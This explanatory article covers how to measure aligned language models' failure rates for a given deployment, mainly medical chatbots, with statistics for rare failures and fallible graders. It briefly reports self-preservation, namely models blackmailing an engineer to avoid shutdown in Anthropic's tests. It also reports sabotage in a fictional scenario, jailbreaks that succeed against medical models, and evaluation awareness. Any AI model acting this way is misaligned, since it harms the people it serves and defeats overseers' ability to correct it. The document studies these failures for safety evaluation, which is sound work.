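# Measuring the safety of aligned language models on the inputs of a particular deployment, with medical information as the main case

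## What a safety score measures, and for which inputs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then use examples and ratings of good and bad answers to train it to be helpful and avoid harmful replies. A model trained this way is called an *aligned model*, and the chatbots that people now ask about symptoms, tablets and test results run on such models. The second stage of training makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so developers, hospitals and regulators want to know how often they still occur. Testers measure this by giving the model a set of inputs and counting the bad outputs, and the count depends heavily on which inputs they choose.

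### How a model answers and how testers score it

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of this *sampling*, the same question can get a sound answer one time and a poor one the next, even if nothing has changed.

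A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software divides each score z by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 99% and 1%, and at T = 2 about 75% and 25%. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. A low temperature makes answers repeatable, but it does not make them safe. If the most likely answer to a question is dangerous, nearly everyone who asks it will get that answer.

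A company that builds a product on a model usually writes a *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users normally do not see. The company might instruct the model to discuss only diabetes, or to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. A *deployment* is the model in actual use, together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and users.

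Testers often use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring procedure. A *grader*, which may be a person or a second model, decides whether each output is a *failure*, meaning that it breaks a safety criterion written down before the test. Graders can miss real failures and mark acceptable outputs as failures, so Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the grader's judgement about it.

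### The failure rate of a deployment

In a chat, a single input x is a *conversation prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including a user's message. The *per-input failure probability*, r(x), is the long-run share of the model's answers that are failures when it answers x repeatedly with the same system prompt and settings.

Here x means the exact text, not just its topic. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

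A deployment receives many different inputs, some of them far more often than others. Its *input distribution*, p(x), gives the probability that the next input is x. The *failure rate* R is the average of r(x) over that distribution:

R = Σ p(x) r(x), summed over all inputs x.

Testers can't list every input, so they group inputs into classes. Each class that they sample and report separately is a *stratum*. In the following example, which uses invented figures, one model serves a general health website and an urgent-care line with the same settings.

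| Stratum | Failure probability | Share of website messages | Share of urgent-care messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 0.01% | 90% | 50% |
| Medication questions | 0.5% | 9% | 30% |
| Emergencies | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| **Failure rate R** | | **0.104%** | **1.155%** |

The website's failure rate is 0.009% + 0.045% + 0.05% = 0.104%, or 1,040 failures per million messages. The urgent-care line's is 0.005% + 0.15% + 1% = 1.155%, or 11,550 per million. The urgent-care line fails about eleven times as often, although both use the same model. On the website, emergencies are one message in a hundred but account for nearly half of all failures.

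R also changes when the model changes and the mix stays the same. If the developer halves the failure probability on emergencies, R falls by about a quarter on the website and by more than two fifths on the urgent-care line. Which of two models is safer can depend on the mix. If a second model failed on 0.1% of routine questions, 0.5% of medication questions and 1% of emergencies, its failure rate would be 0.145% on the website, worse than the first model's, and 0.4% on the urgent-care line, about a third of the first model's.

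A benchmark score has the same form as R, but with the benchmark's own mix of inputs in place of p(x). A difference between the inputs tested and the inputs met in use is a *distribution shift*, and it can make the score higher or lower than the deployment's real rate. A benchmark with no emergencies will make the model in the example look safer than it is, while one made up entirely of emergencies will give 5%, far above either deployment's real rate. Many benchmarks are hard on purpose. Zhao compares them to driving practice in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres to find weaknesses. This is a good way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they will cause trouble on the road. *Evaluation awareness* can also distort the score, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

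### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots. John Musa, who managed software development at Bell Labs, wanted tests to resemble real use, so he based them on an operational profile, a complete list of the operations a system performs with the probability of each. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traced the concept to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, he worked through the example of a disguised AT&T call-forwarding product. He assigned 85 of the 500 test cases (17%) to processing fax calls, in line with the profile. Musa counted any departure from what the user needed as a failure, whatever its cause in the code, and he adjusted the test frequencies so that critical operations were tested enough.

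The profile matters because a count of faults does not measure how often users run into them. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), an account of a large industrial system, attributes the gap between expected reliability and the reliability measured in beta testing to a difference in operational profile.

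Researchers have since applied the idea to machine learning. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) defines a classifier's misclassification rate with the same weighted sum, written as an integral. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. Zhao reports that in their evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's tasks resembled the easier test and 20% the harder one, about 84% of the answers would be correct. With the opposite mix, about 62% would be. These mixes are assumptions, as were the profiles in the evaluation.

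Musa thought it was usually not difficult to estimate how often each operation occurs, because the business side of a company tended to have the data. It is harder for a chatbot than for a telephone system with a finite menu of operations, because patients can type anything, in any language and with any history. Privacy rules also limit what developers may keep, and the rare cases that matter most leave few records.

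### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument that safety depends on the setting. They focus mainly on misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model drafting the email has no access to. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse must sit outside the model, for instance in email scanners. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) formalises the problem by deriving a minimum amount of help that an attacker can get from a useful model if the attacker can imitate a legitimate user's request and history.

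This argument does not carry over directly to a patient who asks a sincere question and gets a wrong answer. Narayanan and Kapoor put overreliance on flawed medical advice outside their scope and add that studying models makes sense for that problem. The formula for R still leads to a similar conclusion, for a different reason, because R depends on p(x) and testing cannot show who will use the model or what they will ask.

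In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe replies that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. The formula also supports his view. If one model has a lower r(x) than another on every input, it has the lower failure rate in every deployment. And R can never exceed the failure probability of the worst stratum, so the model in the example cannot fail on more than 5% of messages in any deployment, provided that its rates within each stratum hold. A developer can know facts of this kind when deciding whether to release a model, before knowing all the uses others will find for it.

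*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares two very different tests. One used ordinary public conversations from 2023 and 2024, to which current models wrote new replies. The other was Petri, a tool from Anthropic that invents high-stakes scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. The 11 models in both tests ranked almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.973. This is good evidence for a general disposition that carries across settings, but Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, warn that both tests may be picking up the same common failures, and that their grader, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. A ranking also gives less information than a rate, and when they used the public conversations to predict how often recent OpenAI models misbehaved in real use, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average.

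In medicine, even the ranking of two models can change with the inputs. Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, scored answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, where lower is safer. Med42, a medical variant of the general model Llama3, had a better average than Llama3 on questions written from a patient's point of view (2.0 against 2.2) but a worse one on requests written from a clinician's point of view (1.82 against 1.57). The grader used a different policy for each set, so the inputs may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a hospital that used only one of these scores to choose between the two models could easily choose the wrong one.

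### Ordinary use, attack and harm

People use "safety score" to mean how often a model fails in ordinary use, how badly it can fail under attack, or what harm follows. R measures only how often a model fails in ordinary use.

An attacker looks for the input on which the model is weakest, rather than drawing inputs from p(x), and tries it as often as he likes, so the highest r(x) he can find matters far more than the average. The search for such inputs is called *red teaming*. Corbeil and colleagues' family of small medical models refused nearly all the unsafe requests in a test that stated them plainly. But on a set of jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's training, most of these models complied about half the time and refused only about a fifth of the time. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves red teaming out of its guide to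 evaluation practice and treats it as a separate kind of work.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the user believes it, whether anyone catches the error, and how much time there is to correct it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a reliable system can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and an unreliable one can be safe if its frequent failures are harmless. The invented website has 500 failures on emergencies and 90 on routine questions per million messages. If one in ten emergency failures and one in a thousand routine failures injure someone, emergencies cause 50 injuries per million messages and routine questions cause about 0.09. Most of the injuries then come from the 1% of messages that are about emergencies, which an ordinary test may barely cover. Risk from failures too rare to appear in such a test is called *tail risk*.

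These questions differ more in medicine than in most uses. The typical user is ill or worried and is not attacking anything, yet some medical safety tests consist largely of requests from wrongdoers. Corbeil and colleagues reproduce one such prompt from a benchmark built on the American Medical Association's code of ethics, a request for a protocol for misusing patients' samples in unauthorised genetic tests. Refusing that request doesn't show what a model will tell someone with chest pain.

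The failures also differ greatly in severity. The patient-safety policy in the same study requires a disclaimer on diagnostic answers, so a correct and sensible reply without one breaks the rule. *Under-triage*, advising less urgent care than the patient needs, can kill. A clinician may notice a wrong dose before it reaches anyone, but a patient alone at home often lacks the knowledge to notice it. *Over-refusal*, declining a request or hedging the answer when the model could have answered safely and usefully, also does harm. The harmfulness scale that Corbeil and colleagues used gives a flat refusal the best possible score, so a model that refused every question about doses would look very safe, even though the parent of a feverish child would have to guess the dose.

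## Why alignment training leaves some probability of failure

Alignment training cannot reduce the probability of a harmful answer to exactly zero. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is always positive, so every possible answer keeps some probability unless the software cuts off the least likely tokens. That probability can be so small that no user will ever see the answer. The risk therefore depends on how much probability remains and on which inputs.

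*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) introduces a mathematical framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. Its main result is that if a model contains a distinct, badly behaved part, however small, some context exists that brings it out.

### The model as a mixture

The framework starts with a function B that gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour. In the paper's first version, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) used politeness and helpfulness as examples. A sentence that insults someone and tells them to see a doctor at once is helpful but rude, while a kind suggestion to stop trying to quit smoking is polite and harmful. The model's behaviour in a context c is the average score of the next sentence it would write:

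B_P(c) = E[B(s)], where s is drawn from P(· | c).

Wolf and colleagues then write the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The idea is that a model learns from many sources, some careful and some reckless, which we can sort into a well-behaved group and an ill-behaved group. The number α is the weight of the ill-behaved group before the model receives any context. In this picture, alignment training makes α small.

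The weight changes once there is a context, because the context is evidence about which component the text comes from. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of the ill-behaved component is

w(c) = αP₋(c) / [αP₋(c) + (1 − α)P₊(c)].

The calculation is easier in odds, where the starting odds, α to 1 − α, are multiplied by the ratio P₋(c)/P₊(c). In an example with invented figures, α is 0.001, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. The ill-behaved component fails on half its answers, and the well-behaved one never fails. A patient pastes in posts from a forum where people trade dangerous home remedies, and each sentence is ten times as likely under the ill-behaved component as under the well-behaved one.

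| Sentences pasted in | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Weight of ill-behaved component | Per-input failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 10 : 999 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 : 999 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 1,000 : 999 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 10,000 : 999 | 91% | 45% |

The model is the same in every row. Context can also lower the weight of the ill-behaved component. If the patient instead writes one sentence that is ten times as likely under the well-behaved component as under the ill-behaved one, that weight falls to about 0.01%.

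### The theorem

The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be greater than zero. The ill-behaved component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ in every context. The two components must also remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must be greater than some positive number β on average.

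Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a context c for which B_P(c) < γ + ε. In words, some context makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved component. The length of context that is enough, counted in sentences, is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Because α appears inside a logarithm, large improvements in alignment lengthen the required context only a little. If β = log 10, which matches the tenfold ratio in the example, and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough when α is one in a thousand, and eight are enough when α is one in a million. Reducing the ill-behaved component's weight a thousandfold therefore adds only three sentences.

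Wolf and colleagues extend the result to system prompts and conversations. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the amount of text needed to make the model misbehave, in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so it also takes more text to make the model misbehave. By the same logic, a model that has started misbehaving needs about as much good text to recover as it took to make it misbehave, according to the first version of the paper.

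They also ran experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, now an old model. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. The original model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, close to the length that their fitted values implied. Across the behaviours they tested, they estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30, which would make α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. If α is anywhere near that small, a test with neutral questions would practically never bring out the ill-behaved component, and nearly all the risk from it would come from contexts that favour it. However, the estimates are rough and depend on the stand-in.

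### How much the theorem proves

The theorem proves that a harmful context exists, which is enough to concern anyone defending against attackers. It does not give the failure rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often patients write something similar by accident. In the invented example, suppose one conversation in a thousand contains three of the forum sentences and the rest contain none. The failure rate is then about 0.075%, and a third of the failures come from those conversations. If only one conversation in 100,000 contains the three sentences, such conversations account for about 0.5% of failures. The theorem holds in both cases, and only data from real use can show which frequency is closer to the truth.

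The theorem covers a model with fixed weights that only the context can influence, so it does not cover safeguards outside the model. A program that blocks impossible doses, or a nurse who reads each answer before it goes out, can stop a failure after the model has produced it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts might act as a guardrail. These measures can also fail, and a tester has to count those failures too.

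The mixture assumption is harder to judge. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the equation by itself assumes almost nothing. The substantive assumptions are in the other two conditions, and requiring the bad component to stay bad in every context is a strong assumption. A model that is careless about supplements might be careful about chest pain. Scoring single sentences also suits insults better than medical advice, because a medical answer can be dangerous for what it leaves out even when each sentence is fine. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs would need a score for the whole answer. Many medical errors also come from missing knowledge, and the well-behaved component would make those errors too, so reducing α would not remove them.

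Some newer evidence supports the general idea. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. The main direction of variation ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to roles such as consultant and reviewer, and the models' default assistant character was near the consultant end. They conclude that alignment training steers a model towards this character but "only loosely tethers" it there. The Bayesian picture fits less well with their finding that a model's position on this axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, since in a simple mixture the evidence from earlier messages keeps its weight. The mixture is probably best taken as a simplified account of why context matters so much, and its numbers should not be taken as predictions for a real chatbot.

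### Uneven coverage by the training data

A more practical reason for uneven safety is that developers directly correct the model's behaviour only in the limited set of conversations they can train on. How it behaves in other conversations depends on how well it generalises.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives guarantees that a model can learn good behaviour from limited feedback through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. The guarantees require that the training data cover the relevant features well enough and that the quality of an answer is a weighted sum of those features. If no training conversation involved an infant, for example, the model could not learn from the ratings how much an infant's age should change the advice. The paper warns that relying on the guarantees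 in safety-critical fields could lead people to underestimate errors. According to *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), the ratings can also be biased on some kinds of input, in which case training favours whatever the biased ratings reward. Its analysis makes the simplifying assumption that the biased inputs form a fixed group.

The clearest recent example comes from tests run in 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its researchers put models from several companies in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents, using tools to carry out a task on their own. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause in Claude 4 was that nearly all its safety training had consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot. They believe that in the agent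 scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned in its first stage of training about how an AI in such a story behaves.

Adding similar examples was not enough to fill the gap. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in scenarios close to the test, and the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A very different dataset, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set of near-test scenarios and contained about 1/28 as much text. Training can therefore carry over to unfamiliar settings, and its effect depends on the content of the examples as well as their resemblance to the test.

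Their results also show that a model can score well on a safety test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the test, and Kutasov and colleagues say that this does not guarantee safety in all situations. In a follow-up in the summer of 2026, researchers at Anthropic searched other simulated deployments and again found concerning behaviour. These results come from a developer studying its own models in invented scenarios, none of them medical, but they are unusually direct evidence that the range of the training data affects where a model is safe.

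### Fine-tuning for a new purpose

Companies often adapt a model to a field such as medicine by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers found in 2023 that this could weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples were harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two older models, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or computer code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations. Alignment training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the model's parameters, so that later training easily disturbs it. The model may also return towards its behaviour from the first stage of training because that stage used much more text.

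Newer studies report less uniform results. *SafeTune* (2026) covers 16 combinations of model and subject, including medicine and law, and reports that changes in safety are common but depend on both the model and the subject. Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. One medical version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.795 on one benchmark of harmful requests and 0.221 on another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model trained on mathematics problems was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. The effect of medical fine-tuning on safety is also inconsistent. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language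 Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety improved in one family of medical models and worsened in three others.

The effects of safety training can also survive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tool-using agents that kept their safety gains when they were later trained for helpfulness, perhaps because safety and helpfulness overlap more in such tasks than in chat. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't assume that the model has become less safe or that it has stayed as safe, and has to test the version it will release. Much of this research counts refusals of harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what advice a sincere patient would get.

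### Instructions, long conversations and tools

A deployment can move a model away from its training conditions without changing the model, because the system prompt can give the assistant a different name or role. In one of Anthropic's fictional tests, which offered the model a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Lu and colleagues found that the further a role prompt moved a model from its usual assistant character, the more often it answered harmful requests, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was not the only factor, since the "demon" role gave more harmful answers than the "angel" role even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

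Real instructions can be stranger than those in a test. A forum post, *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations*, gives examples from coding tools, including warnings in capital letters and loops that feed a model the same prompt all night, unattended. It also points out that a model without access to the current date may mistake a real request for a fictional one.

Long conversations are a particular concern in health because people return to the same chat when they are ill or distressed. In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", quoted in the press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. The company's example was a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks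 the company's rules.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, from 2024, in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. To find which subjects cause drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations of each type, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed close to their assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Emotional disclosure by the user was one trigger, and nobody was attacking the model. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the drift, and a test made up of long coding sessions would miss most of it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates meant to help the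 chatbot notice risk that builds up over time.

Tools and surrounding software have mixed effects on a model's safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, software that organises a model's work into steps. Across 60,112 scored evaluations, two scaffolds changed the combined safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe result in every 14 cases. The effects varied widely between models. On questions that tested whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

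Part of the drop came from the test format. When the scaffold split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, and Gringras found that changing from multiple-choice to open questions could by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the scaffold explained only 0.5%. This is evidence that adding software does not always make a model less safe, but individual models had opposite results, so a company should still test the exact configuration it plans to use.

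Training a model to use tools can reduce its safety more than connecting it to them does. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), models trained on harmless agent tasks such as web navigation later completed more harmful tasks and refused fewer of them.

Even a developer with full control over testing can miss such problems. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built to work alone for long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing evaluations had not detected this. Because staff were monitoring the model, they could pause access, write new tests based on what they had seen, and strengthen the safeguards before restoring access.

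## How to estimate a failure rate from a sample

Even when a company tests the exact configuration it plans to release, it sees only a sample of the answers users will get. Suppose testers draw 10,000 inputs at random from the deployment's mix, collect one answer to each and find 10 failures. Their best estimate of the failure rate R is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Another 10,000 inputs might have produced 6 failures or 15, so the testers should also report a *confidence interval*. This is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

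### Intervals for rare failures

If each output fails independently with probability R, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper-Pearson method derives the interval from it. For 10 failures in 10,000 outputs, the lower limit is the rate at which 10 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.05%. The upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 0.18%. A common shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.04% to 0.16%. The shortcut is useless when there are no failures, because the interval then has zero width.

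Even after 10,000 outputs, the upper limit is nearly four times the lower one. Precision depends mostly on the number of failures, because with k failures the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate. Reducing it to a tenth of the estimate takes about 100 failures, which means 100,000 outputs at a rate of 0.1% and 10 million at 0.001%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labelled outputs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

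Public safety tests are far smaller than this. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that some researchers use as few as 40. In the paper's example, 75 failures on 150 prompts give an interval of 42% to 58%. That is precise enough to show an attack often works, but if a deployment fails once in a thousand answers, 150 prompts will probably produce no failures.

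### When the test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is R, the chance that n independent outputs are all safe is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives R ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n outputs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. Three hundred safe answers give a bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. In the experiments of *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2,000 outputs per model typically contained no failure. That gives a bound of 0.15%, which would allow 1,500 failures in a million messages.

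Testers can use the same formula to choose a sample size. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 public conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs in 0.003% of answers. To show that a rate is below one in a million, testers would need to grade about three million outputs and find no failures. Researchers also use indirect methods for such rare failures, including importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts.

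The expected number of failures is a different quantity from the chance of seeing any. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance and users send a million queries, the expected number is n × R = 1. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − R)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%.

There is a 37% chance of no failure and a 26% chance of two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in a footnote and treats the chance of at least one failure as approximately equal to n × R, which would make a failure certain. The approximation works only when n × R is small. With 10,000 queries, for instance, both are about 1%.

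The 63% also depends on the failures being independent, while the expected number of failures does not. Suppose a faulty update goes out on one day in a hundred and causes 100 failures that day. The average is still one failure a day, but 99 days out of 100 have none. A company that monitored its chatbot for a week would probably conclude that the chatbot never failed.

### Weighting the strata

A random sample of 10,000 messages from the invented health website in the first section would contain only about 100 emergencies. Testers can get more information by deciding how many inputs to draw from each stratum and then weighting the results. If w_s is the share of the deployment's messages in stratum s, n_s the number of outputs tested and k_s the number of failures, the stratified estimator is

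R̂ = Σ w_s k_s / n_s.

Writing r̂_s for k_s/n_s, its estimated variance is

Var(R̂) = Σ w_s² r̂_s (1 − r̂_s) / n_s,

and the standard error is the square root of that. The following invented results are for the website.

| Stratum | Share of messages | Outputs tested | Failures | Failure rate in stratum | Contribution to R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 90% | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.018% |
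| Medication questions | 9% | 3,600 | 18 | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Emergencies | 1% | 1,400 | 70 | 5% | 0.050% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **10,000** | **89** | | **0.113%** |

Without weights, 89 failures in 10,000 would give a rate of 0.89%, which is nearly eight times too high. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.022 percentage points, and testers would need about 24,000 randomly drawn messages to get the same precision. About 70% of the variance comes from routine questions, because they make up most of the traffic and the test found only one failure among them. The standard error depends heavily on that one failure, so it is not very reliable. The exact interval for one failure in 5,000 extends to 0.11%, and a rate that high among routine questions would bring the website's overall failure rate to about 0.2%.

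Testers can use the same results to estimate the failure rate for another deployment without running the model again. Weighting them by the urgent-care line's shares of 50%, 30% and 20% gives an estimate of 1.16%, with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. More generally, testers can weight each tested input x by p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the test's probability of drawing x.

This works only if the shares are right and the failure rate within each stratum is the same in the test as on the website. If emergencies make up 2% of the website's messages instead of 1%, with correspondingly fewer routine questions, the estimate rises from 0.113% to 0.163%. That change is more than twice the standard error, which doesn't account for errors in the shares. The second condition fails if the test emergencies are textbook descriptions of heart attacks while real patients write that they feel "a bit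 off".

Weighting cannot help when a kind of input is missing from the test. If the test has no emergencies, k_s/n_s is 0/0 for that stratum. Dropping the stratum and rescaling the other weights to total 100% assumes that the model fails on emergencies as often as it does, on average, on all other inputs. Without that assumption, the emergency failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The total failure rate would then be between 0.063% and 1.063% for the website, and between 0.16% and 20.16% for the urgent-care line.

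Sheahan and Carroll had this problem with real data. The public chats they used contained little of the long, tool-based work that models now do. Their predictions of real-world rates had errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with such work than for the other kinds.

### When the grader makes mistakes

In the examples so far, the grader was always right. Suppose instead that a second model grades a million outputs, of which 0.1% are real failures. It catches 90% of the failures (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe outputs (its *false-positive rate*).

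| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe outputs | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | **5,895** | **994,105** | **1,000,000** |

The grader flags 0.59% of outputs, almost six times the true failure rate, and only 15% of the flagged outputs are actual failures. Safe outputs are so common that even a small error rate on them produces more flags than the failures do. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a grader overstates the failure rate when failures are rare and understates it when they are common. With these error rates, the grader switches from overstating to understating at a true failure rate of about 4.8%.

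A correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 can undo this bias. Rogan and Gladen devised it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate:

R̂ = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%, which is the true failure rate. In practice, testers have to estimate the grader's error rates from outputs that people have also labelled, and when failures are rare, small errors in those estimates change the result a lot. Here, estimating the false-positive rate at 0.4% would give a corrected failure rate of 0.21%, and estimating it at 0.6% would give a negative one.

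Suppose people have confirmed 1,000 outputs as safe and the grader wrongly flags five of them. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is then about 0.16% to 1.16%, and the corrected failure rate could be from zero to about 0.48%. The standard error of the correction is about 0.25 percentage points. If people instead labelled 1,000 random outputs and counted the failures, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points.

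Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader estimates the failure rate better than the same number of human labels alone, in the best case, where the grader can label unlimited outputs for free. The grader's advantage is greatest when about half the outputs are failures. By their formula, if the failure rate is 0.1%, a grader that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs must err on fewer than about one output in a thousand to beat human labels alone. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to do so on that data. They also show how to divide the human labels between safe and unsafe outputs. At low failure rates, nearly all the labels should go to safe outputs.

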